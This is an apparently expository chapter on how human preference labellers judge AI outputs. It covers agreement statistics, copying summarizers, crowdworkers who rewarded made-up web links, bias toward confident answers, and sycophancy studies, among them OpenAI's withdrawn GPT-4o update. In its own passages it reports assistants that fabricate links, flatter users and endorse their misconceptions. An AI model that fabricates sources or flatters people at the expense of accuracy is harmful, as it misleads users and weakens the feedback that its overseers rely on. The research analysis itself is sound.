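Each bracket measures how far a pool leans towards or away from an option, compared with an even split. If we list the researchers' leanings for every option of every comparison, and do the same for the labellers, the formula gives the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The cosine is 1 only if the lists are proportional, meaning that labellers lean the same way as researchers on every comparison, with strengths that differ only by a constant factor. Random clicking weakens a pool's leanings without changing their direction, so it lowers the agreement rates but does not change the cosine. In the two imaginary cases with 75% agreement, the cosine is 1 when the labellers err independently and 0.5 when they all err together.

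*Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) uses a similar measure, based on a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. It divides the agreement between two pools by the square root of the product of each pool's internal agreement. The agreement scores correct for chance using how often each pool gives each answer. When responses appear in shuffled order, as in preference labelling, 1/K also corrects for chance.

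In one study, people in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur separately labelled facial expressions in videos, producing four million judgements. On contentment, labellers within Mexico City agreed moderately well with each other (0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), as did those within Kuala Lumpur (0.64), but there was no agreement between the two cities (−0.03). Labellers in each city shared an idea of what contentment looks like, but the two cities' ideas were unrelated. On awe, agreement between Mexico City and Budapest was only 0.08, but agreement within each city was only 0.12. Correcting for the low agreement within each city raised the score between them to 0.69, so most of their apparent disagreement was noise rather than a cultural difference.

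#### Ziegler's two tasks

The appendix table of Ziegler and colleagues contains all three rates, apparently from the same sample of questions. For happy continuations, the calculation is

(0.44 − 0.25) / √[(0.62 − 0.25)(0.38 − 0.25)] = 0.19 / 0.219 = 0.87,

and for Reddit summaries it is

(0.38 − 0.25) / √[(0.61 − 0.25)(0.46 − 0.25)] = 0.13 / 0.275 = 0.47.

The standard errors are roughly 0.24 and 0.19, if the errors in the three rates are independent.

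On continuations, the labellers were inconsistent, but their preferences were broadly similar to the researchers'. If the labellers' preferences had been proportional to the researchers', a researcher and a labeller would have agreed 47% of the time, and the observed 44% is well within the margin of error. More labels per question would probably have brought the two groups closer together. On summaries, proportional preferences would have given 52% agreement, but the observed rate was 38%. The labellers agreed with each other more on summaries than on continuations, but they favoured something other than what the researchers wanted. This fits the behaviour of the finished model, which mostly copied sentences from the post.

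The result depends on the table being right. If two of its row labels were swapped and the main text is correct, the cosines would be 0.49 for continuations and 0.97 for summaries, which would reverse the conclusion. The copying gives some reason to trust the table, because it is independent evidence that summaries were the task on which labellers and researchers disagreed. But 100 questions and two researchers are a small sample for a measurement this sensitive. Quadrupling the number of questions would cut the error for summaries to about 0.1.

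#### Stiennon's summaries

The headline rates of Stiennon and colleagues lack the third ingredient. They give 77% for a labeller and a researcher and 73% for two researchers on summaries from one small model, but no rate for two labellers on those summaries. Borrowing the 72% from their training data gives

(0.77 − 0.50) / √[(0.73 − 0.50)(0.72 − 0.50)] = 0.27 / 0.225 = 1.20,

which is impossible for a true cosine. Sampling error could be responsible, since the uncertainty in the two headline rates alone makes the result imprecise by about 0.14. The borrowed rate could also be wrong for this material. For the cosine to be 1 or less, labellers would have to agree with each other at least 82% of the time on these summaries. That is possible if they had learned the researchers' priorities and applied them more consistently than the researchers did, but no published figure confirms it. Wong and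 colleagues note that Spearman's correction occasionally produces values above 1 as well.

In the final evaluations, two labellers agreed 73% of the time, as did a labeller and a researcher, but this time the rate for two researchers is missing. If two researchers also agreed 73% of the time, the cosine would be 1. If they agreed 80% of the time, as they did on the easiest comparisons, it would be 0.88. These figures show no sign of the large gap in the earlier project on the same kind of task, but they are too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

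The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers is compatible with very different amounts of systematic disagreement. If researchers agreed with each other 63% of the time, and so did crowdworkers, the cosine would be 1 and all the disagreement would be noise. If agreement within both groups was 73%, as was typical of the other projects, the cosine would be 0.57. A few dozen hours of extra labelling on the same 320 comparisons would have distinguished these possibilities.

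#### What the cosine can miss

Two pools can prefer the same responses and still have a low cosine if they find different comparisons hard. Suppose that on a question about history, all researchers prefer response A, but labellers, who know less about the subject, split 60 to 40 in its favour. On a question about tone, all labellers prefer A and the researchers split 60 to 40. The majority of each pool picks A both times, but the cosine is only 0.38. A project that gets a low value should therefore check whether the two majorities differ on individual comparisons.

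A bias that both pools share does not lower the cosine. If researchers and labellers are equally impressed by confident answers, the cosine can still be 1. Only a reference from outside both pools, such as a checked fact or an expert's judgement, can reveal such a bias.

The formula also assumes that people choose independently, so it cannot use the 95% agreement among researchers who had discussed their choices. Collusion would break the assumption too. Wong and colleagues suggest having trusted people relabel a random part of a dataset, with at least two labels for each item. If the crowdworkers agree with each other much more than the trusted people do, Wong and colleagues suspect either that the workers copied from each other or that the instructions were so simple that they no longer capture the task.

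### Whether labellers depart from the reference together

Where a project has a fixed reference judgement, it can test more directly whether labellers' errors are independent. Suppose that there are two options and that one labeller departs from the reference on a share e₁ of the comparisons and another on a share e₂. The two disagree with each other exactly when one of them departs and the other does not. If their departures are independent, the expected rate of disagreement is

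e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁).

If two labellers each disagree with the researchers on 20% of comparisons, independently of each other, they should disagree with each other on 32%. If they disagree with each other on fewer, they tend to depart from the researchers on the same comparisons. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) developed a general form of this test in *Beyond accuracy* to find out whether people and image-recognition systems make the same mistakes. They count how often two judges are both right or both wrong, and rescale the result so that 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means complete overlap. Systems overlapped strongly with one another, and people overlapped with other people, but in two of the experiments systems and people overlapped hardly more than chance.

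In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) compared expert preferences with a formula. They were looking for crystals with "flat bands", in which the energy of the electrons barely changes with their momentum, because such materials can have unusual magnetic or superconducting properties. The formula scores flatness by measuring the width of a band. Ten experts judged which crystal had the flatter band in each of the same 200 pairs. Excluding pairs where either the experts' majority or the formula favoured neither crystal, the two agreed 83% of the time.

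In 44 of the 45 possible pairs among ten experts, the two experts disagreed with each other less often than independent errors would predict. Shared preferences could explain this, but so could some comparisons being hard for everyone. Suppose that nobody gets the easy half of the comparisons wrong, and that each expert has an independent 40% chance of error on the other half. Each expert is then wrong 20% of the time overall, and the formula for independent errors predicts that two experts will disagree on 32% of comparisons. They would actually disagree on 24%, even without any shared preference.

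Okabe and colleagues dealt with this by grouping comparisons according to how far apart the two crystals were on the formula's score, and predicting the disagreement within each group. They also simulated experts who found some comparisons hard but had no shared preference against the formula. In these simulations, difficulty could at most make experts as likely to choose against the formula as with it. The count of 44 out of 45 came up in 4 to 9% of simulations, so it is weak evidence by itself. The size of the shortfall is much stronger evidence. Real experts disagreed 7.5 percentage points less than predicted, compared with about 3.6 points in the simulations, and none of the 400 simulations reached 7.5 points. On six comparisons, at least eight real experts had a preference and at least 80% of those chose against the formula. The simulations produced an average of 0.48 such comparisons.

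The experts did share a criterion, and it was probably a sensible one. The formula counted only bands that stayed close to a certain energy along at least half of the sampled path, whereas the experts also gave credit for shorter flat stretches. Some of the crystals the formula would have rejected are known materials with interesting electronic properties. The test can't establish who is right, though. It detects only that people depart from a reference together, so it would have given the same result if some feature of the plots had misled all the experts.

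Preference labelling adds a difficulty that the crystal project did not have, because the reference is usually a person. In the final evaluations of Stiennon and colleagues, a labeller differed from a researcher 27% of the time. If labellers had differed from the researchers independently of each other, two labellers would have agreed on 61% of comparisons, but they agreed on 73%. Random errors by the researchers could account for all of the extra 12 points, because whenever a researcher makes a mistake, every labeller who chose sensibly differs from the reference at once. The cosine of 1 for researchers who agree with each other 73% of the time shows this. The excess therefore does not prove that the labellers share a bias. To run this test on preference labels, a project needs a reference with very little noise, such as the choices that researchers settle on after discussing each comparison.

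## When labellers rewarded copied text and dead links

If the appendix table in Ziegler and colleagues' paper is right, their labellers shared a preference about Reddit summaries that the researchers did not hold. The finished policy suggests that the labellers preferred copied text. After training on 60,000 labels, it wrote summaries mostly by copying whole sentences from the source text, and the labellers liked these better than summaries written by people.

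### A policy that learned to copy

Ziegler and colleagues trained one policy on Reddit posts from a collection called TL;DR, where each post comes with its writer's own summary, and another on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Both started from a version of GPT-2 that had not been trained to summarize, and they learned only from the labellers' choices, not from the human-written reference summaries. The Reddit policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time, and the news policy 98%. For an article about a solar-powered plane stuck in China, the reference summary condensed the story into two short sentences, while the policy copied the journalist's lines, including one about an overnight pit stop that had stretched to two and a half weeks.

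The policies were fairly selective about what they copied. The Reddit policy opened with the first three words of the post 28% of the time, but almost never when those words included a greeting such as "hi" or "hey". But the untrained model also skipped greetings, so this doesn't show that the reward model had learned anything beyond rewarding copied text.

To evaluate the policies, Ziegler and colleagues took 1,024 texts from each collection, had three labellers compare the summaries of each text, and used the majority's choice. They also tested a baseline with no learning, which used the first three sentences of the text as its summary.

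| Winner and loser | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy beat the human-written reference | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences beat the human-written reference | 97% | 89% |
| Trained policy beat a model trained to imitate the references | 97% | 80% |
| First three sentences beat the trained policy | 55% | 60% |

The labellers thus slightly preferred the first three sentences to the output of a policy trained on 60,000 of their pool's own labels.

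### Accuracy or a shortcut

One explanation is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. For each model, the researchers checked 30 summaries from each collection, counting a summary as accurate if the text supported everything in it. The copying policies were accurate on 26 of the Reddit posts and 29 of the news articles. Models trained to imitate the references were accurate on only 8 and 19, because they paraphrased badly, often swapping names or merging separate sentences. The untrained model was accurate on 6 of each.

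The instructions also favoured copying. They told labellers that a summary is bad if it includes information that is not in the text, and for news articles they warned against quotations that do not appear word for word, but they did not mention copying. When the untrained model happened to copy, its summary was accurate, so labellers chose it and training made copying more common. On this account, the labellers followed the researchers' instructions, which were missing a criterion.

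But the missing criterion cannot explain why the human-written summaries lost. People do not usually summarize their own posts so inaccurately that their summaries should lose 96% of the time. Labellers also had instructions to look for a useful summary that covers the important points and makes sense on its own, and the first three sentences of a Reddit post are often just background. Ziegler and colleagues therefore suggest that some labellers were mainly checking whether the text was copied, because that is quick. Once labellers find a sentence word for word in the post, they don't need to check it further, whereas they may have to compare a paraphrase with several parts of the post.

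Always picking the copied summary can be a good shortcut at first. Suppose copied summaries are accurate 90% of the time and an early model's paraphrases 20% of the time. The copy will be the only accurate summary in 72% of pairs (0.9 × 0.8) and the paraphrase in 2% (0.1 × 0.2), so a labeller who always picks the copy will rarely choose the less accurate summary. Now suppose the other summary is written by a person and is also accurate 90% of the time. Each will be the only accurate one in 9% of pairs, so the shortcut no longer helps the labeller choose the accurate summary. A labeller who keeps using it will also miss whatever the person did better.

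Quality control was poorly suited to catching this. Scale AI tested its freelancers on questions built from the untrained model's samples, and a labeller who favoured copied text would usually have answered those well. New labels also went into training almost immediately, so by the time Scale AI identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices.

Nobody observed the labellers at work, so the shortcut is an inference, and the news articles are weaker evidence for it than the Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues later found that their own carefully trained contractors also preferred the first three sentences of news articles to the references, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. Much of this gap came from the extracts being longer, but a small lead remained after adjusting for length. The researchers examined 20 cases where the extract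 had won by at least three points. In 13, the reference left out a key point, probably because news sites write these highlights for readers who have already seen the headline. In 10, the reference contained information that the article did not. They concluded that the contractors had judged reasonably. Some of the 84% on news articles may therefore reflect poor references.

### What closer contact with labellers changed

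On Reddit posts, the contractors who worked for Stiennon and colleagues did not much like extracts. In three sample evaluations, the opening two sentences of a post scored 7 out of 7 for accuracy each time, but only 3, 1 and 2 for overall quality. The human-written references scored 6, 6 and 7. One extract gave the ages of a worker and her boss and said she had two jobs, but left out the mistake she was asking for advice about. These labellers could see that a summary was accurate and still reject it as useless, which the labellers in the earlier project seldom seem to have done. This is the best evidence that how people labelled, not the quality of the references, decided the earlier result on Reddit posts.

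Stiennon and colleagues had set out to fix the mismatch. They labelled comparisons themselves first, then trained contractors with feedback. They also sent out comparisons in large batches and retrained the models between batches, which left time to inspect the labels. When contractors disagreed on shared questions, the researchers could show them the cases. Contractors could also raise difficult comparisons in a chat room or during office hours, and sometimes discussed disagreements with a researcher on a video call.

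Before comparing two summaries, contractors had to write down what they thought each one meant, without having seen the post. The researchers added this step because someone who already knows the story may not notice that a summary is ambiguous. It probably also made contractors less tempted to reward copied text as a shortcut, since by then they had already done much of the work that the shortcut avoids.

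To check whether standards were drifting, the researchers included comparisons in most batches between reference summaries and summaries from the same kind of model each time. The contractors' preference stayed roughly constant. All this work took thousands of hours of labelling and a good deal of the researchers' time.

Policies trained on these labels no longer mostly copied the post. Stiennon and colleagues measured copying as the share of a summary's adjacent word pairs that also appear, in the same order, in the post. After training on human feedback, this share fell from 49% to 46% for their larger model and rose from 49% to 53% for the smaller one.

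Labellers still had some preference for copied text, and so did the researchers. Given two summaries from a small model, the researchers chose the one with more copied text 62% of the time, and labellers did so 58% of the time. When both summaries came from the larger trained policy, the labellers' figure fell to 53%. Copying may be a reasonable sign of quality when a model paraphrases badly, and labellers seem to have relied on it less as the paraphrases improved. The larger reward model was less discriminating than the labellers, scoring the first three sentences of a Reddit post above the human-written summary 44% of the time.

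Better labels only partly explain the fall in copying. Stiennon and colleagues also used larger models and started from a policy that had already learned to imitate human summaries. Ziegler and colleagues had also tried starting from such a policy, which reduced whole-sentence copying to 6% on Reddit posts and 30% on news articles, even with their original labelling arrangements. Their labellers still preferred the policy that copied more, by 80% to 20% on Reddit posts.

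The contractors agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, which suggests that enough effort can close most of such a gap, at least for short summaries. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from training, because the researchers also screened contractors for agreement and kept dismissing the weakest performers. Removing people who disagree raises a pool's agreement rate even if nobody learns anything. Leaving out the labels of contractors who agreed less often did not improve the reward model, so differences among those who stayed may not have mattered much, but that test did not include the people who had already been removed. To measure the effect of training alone, a project would have to test everyone before and after it, including those it would normally dismiss.

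### Links that led nowhere

Anthropic gave its labellers much more freedom. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about which response was more helpful. They did not filter people by agreement, hoping that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked dataset. They tried having crowdworkers review one another's conversations. But people who discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, so a low score did not necessarily mean that someone had been careless.

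The crowdworkers often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work. The assistant had no internet access and made them up. Bai and colleagues point out that such lies are among the easiest to expose, but they give no figure for how often this happened.

Missing instructions don't explain much this time, because the researchers had told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward only honest responses. On a separate page of detailed instructions, they warned that the assistant often made up websites, and asked crowdworkers to treat any link with great suspicion and to check specific claims. Some people may not have read that page. Those who had read it still had a reason to hurry, because most of the data came from Mechanical Turk, which paid by the task. Bai and colleagues note that this encouraged quicker conversations. Opening a link takes only a few seconds,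 but there was no penalty for skipping it.

The reward model trained on these choices had a related weakness. Bai and colleagues tested it on a separate set of comparisons designed to measure helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It picked the better response 86% of the time, compared with an average of 75% for people in another team's test. But it was confidently wrong on three comparisons, and in all three it scored a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, someone asks how US presidential elections work. The better response is an apology for not knowing and a suggestion to try Google. The worse one, supposedly based on a government website, explains the Electoral College at length but gives the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538, and the number needed to win as 250 instead of 270.

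These failures are weaker evidence about crowdworkers than the dead links are. Anthropic's researchers wrote the misleading election answer, whereas the reward model had trained only on responses from language models. Bai and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have erred because the text was unlike anything in its training data. Crowdworkers shown the same pairs might have chosen differently from the reward model. It is also not obvious that a labeller asked to reward both helpfulness and honesty should like an answer that offers no help. Training on the labels did make the larger models somewhat more honest, improving their scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

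### What is cheap to check

In each of these cases, labellers seem to have given more weight to qualities they could see at once than to qualities that take work to verify. They could see on the page that a sentence matched the post, that an answer included a link, or that an explanation was thorough and well written, but they would have had to leave the page to find out whether the link worked or how many electors there are. Much the same habit had opposite effects on truthfulness. In summarization, labellers had the source on the screen, so the quick check favoured summaries that were true but poor. It favoured answers that merely looked well researched in open conversation, where there was no source to compare with.

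Bai and colleagues expect the problem to grow as errors become harder to spot, since labellers stop penalizing errors once they are subtle enough. When asked about the origin of the word "gaol", their assistant gave a plausible history with Old French and Medieval Latin forms, and they note that most readers would need reference material to find its mistakes.

Unpaid users show a similar pattern. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing answers from AI systems that search the web. They tended to prefer answers with more citations. On about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Irrelevant citations were associated with preference almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285 in a Bradley-Terry model. For either type,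 a one-unit difference on the study's normalized scale would turn an even choice into roughly 57 to 43. These are correlations, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways. Experiments that change only how confident an answer sounds can isolate the effect of this kind of cue more cleanly.

People who know the subject seem less likely to reward irrelevant citations. *SciArena* (2025) had 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, compare answers to scientific questions after an hour of training. Supporting citations again counted in an answer's favour (0.155), but irrelevant or contradicting ones counted against it (−0.154), and the number of citations hardly mattered (0.039). Experts who already know a cited paper can often tell whether it fits without opening it. However, the two projects also differed in their questions, sources and formatting,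 so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the *SciArena* comparisons, adjusting for the length and content of the answers. The researchers who labelled them preferred fewer citations, spread over more sources. In a second dataset of 169 comparisons, annotators with PhD-level training were less likely to prefer answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list. Penalizing this mismatch is sensible, but a reader can spot it without opening any of the sources. Hou and colleagues warn that experts also take shortcuts when judging citations, and recommend giving them clear criteria and tools that show the relevant passages from each source.

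## Confident and agreeable answers

Labellers notice an answer's tone without having to check its claims. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They had language models answer requests in different tones, then checked the answers for errors themselves and compared their findings with those of crowdworkers.

### Errors in confident answers

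Five models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. The researchers added a hidden instruction to most of the prompts. One instruction was to answer cautiously and with uncertainty, as if the model did not know the topic. Another was to answer authoritatively and persuasively, as if it knew the topic well. Two others were to use very simple language and to use very technical language. When one model was asked how to make sloe gin, its cautious answer said it did not know the drink and described ordinary gin instead, while its authoritative answer began with a recipe.

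Three separate groups of Prolific crowdworkers judged the 1,500 outputs. The first group scored overall quality from 1 to 5. The second marked seven kinds of error and was instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The third rated how complex and how "assertive and persuasive" each output was. The researchers marked errors in a sample of 300 outputs. They put "expert" in quotation marks when describing their own labels, and their main advantage was probably care rather than subject knowledge.

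The table shows how often each group found a factual error and how often it found that an output misrepresented the request, for instance by changing a detail of the article being summarized. The table leaves out refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Misrepresented request, crowdworkers | Misrepresented request, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
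| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

As the answers became more confident in tone, the crowdworkers found fewer factual errors and the researchers found more. Hosking and colleagues think the cautious answers actually contained fewer errors, because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

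Random error alone would not make the two rates move in opposite directions. Suppose the crowd flags a share d of the answers that contain an error and a share f of those that do not, whatever the tone. If T is the true share of answers with an error, the crowd flags

f + (d − f)T.

This rate rises with T as long as the crowd flags faulty answers more often than sound ones. If f is zero, the cautious answers give d = 7.1/12.5, or 57%. At that d, the crowd should have flagged 14% of the authoritative answers, but it flagged 2.2%, which gives a d of 9%. The crowd therefore seems less likely to catch an error when the answer sounds authoritative, which makes this a shared bias.

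The crowdworkers found irrelevant material about as often as the researchers did, in 14.6% of cautious answers and 3.9% of authoritative ones, compared with 14.6% and 5.3% for the researchers. Hosking and colleagues report that neither tone nor complexity significantly affected how crowdworkers judged relevance, formatting or self-contradiction. The researchers had expected technical language to make answers seem more trustworthy, but complexity did not significantly change how many factual errors the crowdworkers found. Complexity did affect their judgements of repetition, which they found in only 3.2% of the technical answers, while the researchers found it in 15.2%.

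### Other explanations for the gap

The researchers' sample is small. Their percentages correspond to errors in 6 of 48 cautious answers and 14 of 57 authoritative ones, so the 12-point rise has a standard error of about 7 points and could be chance. The case for bias does not depend on that rise, though. If the true error rate had stayed the same and the crowdworkers had made only random mistakes, they would have reported a steady rate, but their rate fell by more than two thirds in a sample several times as large. Without bias, the true rate would have had to fall at least as steeply, which the researchers' sample makes very unlikely.

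The researchers also knew what they expected to find and could see the tone of each answer as they judged it, so they may have searched confident answers harder for errors. But they had expected technical language to hide errors too, and they found fewer errors in the technical answers than in the simple ones, which is the opposite of what they would have found if they had been marking to fit their hypotheses.

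Leaving out refusals could also have distorted the comparison. Refusals made up 24% of the cautious outputs, compared with 3.5% of the outputs with no added instruction, so the remaining cautious answers may have come from easier requests. This could explain why the researchers found few errors in them, but not why the crowdworkers found more errors in them than in the other outputs. Hosking and colleagues reach much the same conclusions when they include the refusals.

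Haste is harder to rule out. Workers received £0.60 for each pair of outputs, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, a worker had to look for seven kinds of error in both outputs. Someone who can look up only a couple of claims will catch a larger share of the errors in a short answer than in a long one. But haste alone would make the number of errors found level off as answers get longer, not fall, so tone probably had an effect too. No group of crowdworkers had extra time, so the experiment cannot show how many of the missed errors they would have caught with it.

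The researchers took the most common answer for each output, which probably made the crowd's rates lower than those of individual workers. If each of four workers has a 20% chance of noticing an error, their pooled answer flags it only about 10% of the time, counting a tie as half.

### From missed errors to higher scores

Outputs that seemed more assertive got higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation for complexity was 0.53. The 0.68 probably overstates the appeal of a confident tone, because the assertiveness rating also covered how persuasive the output was, and good answers tend to be persuasive. The hidden instructions are a better test because the researchers chose the tone. Cautious answers got the lowest scores, while authoritative answers scored only slightly higher than those with no added instruction.

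Even the errors that crowdworkers noticed had a limited effect on quality scores. In an earlier experiment with 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered scores the most, and that factual errors lowered them much less. They also showed workers some answers written for a different prompt. The workers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. A poor overall impression seems to make people see more errors, and a confident tone may have the opposite effect.

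Hosking and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same level of quality. But the models differ in many other ways, and Cohere had also used preference scores in training. A proper test would start from one model and vary only the preference training.

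### Certainty and hedging

In four preference datasets, including the comparisons from *WebGPT*, labellers penalized hedging but did not reward emphasis. Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked in these datasets for hedges such as "I'm not certain" and emphatic phrases such as "I'm sure". Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly rarer in the chosen texts (2.72%, against 2.95%).

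A plain statement already sounds confident to most people. In a trivia task, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the opening words of an answer and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. Participants relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time for emphatic and plain openings alike, but looked it up about 90% of the time when the opening was hedged. A model can therefore benefit from labellers' trust just by leaving out hedges.

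Unpaid users slightly favor confident answers and disfavor those that express doubt. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, used an AI model to decide which of two answers showed more of a given trait, then compared its choices with votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots. On a scale from −1 to 1, the link with winning votes was 0.10 for confident statements, about the same as for factual correctness (0.11), and −0.05 for admitting limits or uncertainty. These links are weak, and confident answers may also be longer or better organized.

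Current reward models penalize hedging too. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including the leader on a standard benchmark, by adding a short expression of doubt to some answers. Some penalty is reasonable, since needless doubt makes a correct answer less useful. But all five models preferred wrong answers without the doubt, even though a wrong answer does less harm when it expresses doubt. When only the correct answer expressed doubt, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. These results describe reward models, not people, so some of the penalty may come from how developers assembled the training data.

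These three projects support the idea that hedging reduces the votes an answer gets, but none of them had researchers and crowdworkers mark errors in the same answers. The evidence that crowdworkers overlook more errors in confident answers still comes mainly from the 2023 experiment, which used older models.

### Agreeing with someone else's mistake

An answer can also win approval by agreeing with the person who asked. Researchers call this sycophancy when a model does it at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in labels from Anthropic's crowdworkers. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and politeness, and used the results to predict the crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors, although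 no feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. An authoritative tone was a stronger predictor than matching beliefs in some versions of the analysis, and truthfulness also helped a response win.

They then collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. A language model produced convincing answers that agreed with the user and corrections that explained the mistake. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that the AI assistant Claude 2 was more likely to accept as true.

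These crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so an answer that agreed with the user did not necessarily flatter them. They were judging two arguments about a fact they could not look up, and they sometimes found the false one more convincing. This resembles failing to spot errors in confident answers, and access to reference material would probably have corrected many of the choices. Sharma and colleagues suggest pooling more people's choices, but this helps only where most people already prefer the correction.

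The preference model used to train Claude 2 also sometimes favoured the false answers. For the hardest misconceptions, it chose them over explained corrections 45% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, it chose them over corrections without explanations 95% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of a preference for agreement, because the false answers had the advantage of including explanations.

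The comparison also favoured the agreeable answers, because each was the one that another preference model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts, while the corrections were not selected this way. The experiment therefore shows how labellers respond to unusually persuasive falsehoods, which may be less common in ordinary training data. Sharma and colleagues warn that a few of the supposed misconceptions may be true.

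### When the labeller is also the user

Users who rate replies to their own messages have more at stake than crowdworkers who rate replies to strangers' questions. They may want reassurance or to hear that they were right. Unlike crowdworkers, they usually have no instructions to reward accuracy, and nobody removes them from the pool for disagreeing with the researchers.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how agreement affects people seeking advice. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves as the narrator of a conflict in which a Reddit community had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They read AI advice that either took the narrator's side or did not, then responded as the narrator. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made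 either agreeable or not. In both experiments, participants rated the quality of the agreeable advice about 9% higher than that of the other advice.

The effect should have been larger for real conflicts if people liked agreement mainly because they had a personal stake. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as the length of the exchange, so they are not conclusive. But they suggest that a crowdworker who imagines being the user may favour agreement about as much as the user does.

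Agreement also affected what people intended to do. After discussing their own conflict with the agreeable chatbot, participants rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who had used the other one, and were 10% less willing to make amends. The study measured this willingness right after the conversation and didn't check whether people later apologized. Still, the results give a reason to treat the agreeable chatbot's higher ratings as a bias and not just a matter of taste, at least for people who would want to know if they were in the wrong.

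Preference data from users and from crowdworkers can differ sharply in how much they favor agreeable responses. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to grade how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They compared preferences from Anthropic's crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena users, and Community Alignment, a dataset in which people from five countries chose among four responses. The table shows how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

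| User's claim | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena users | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested moral or personal claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and much of it is justified, because a good answer to a valid claim should agree with it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple story that labellers generally reward flattery. However, a reward model may still learn from the many valid claims that agreement is good in general. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives mathematical conditions under which training amplifies even a mild preference for agreement.

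Users and crowdworkers differ most in the last row of the table. When a claim about morality or relationships was wrong, Chatbot Arena users strongly favoured the response that agreed with it, while crowdworkers favoured it only slightly. This would be expected if people defend their own conduct more than a stranger's. But the datasets contain different prompts and responses from different models, so the gap may not come entirely from who was judging. On claims with higher stakes, the preference for agreement grew among users (from 7.8% to 16.3%) and shrank among crowdworkers (from 12.5% to 2.9%).

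### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

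Before the release, OpenAI's expert testers and its users had reacted differently to the update. The testers were experienced model designers who knew the company's written standards for model behaviour and spent a lot of time talking to each new version. Some of them felt that this one was "slightly off". A small share of users had tried the update in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different people and compares their ratings, choices and usage. These users seemed to like it, and the automated evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

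OpenAI had also trained the update with a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but OpenAI acknowledges that such feedback can favour agreeable responses. Its early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

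An average over many users includes any liking for flattery that they share, and a larger test would not have removed it. The average still looks more reliable than the impressions of a few testers, which are easy to dismiss as personal taste.

Testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing either, although the company had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time. Some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Their concerns seem more perceptive now than they could have before the launch.

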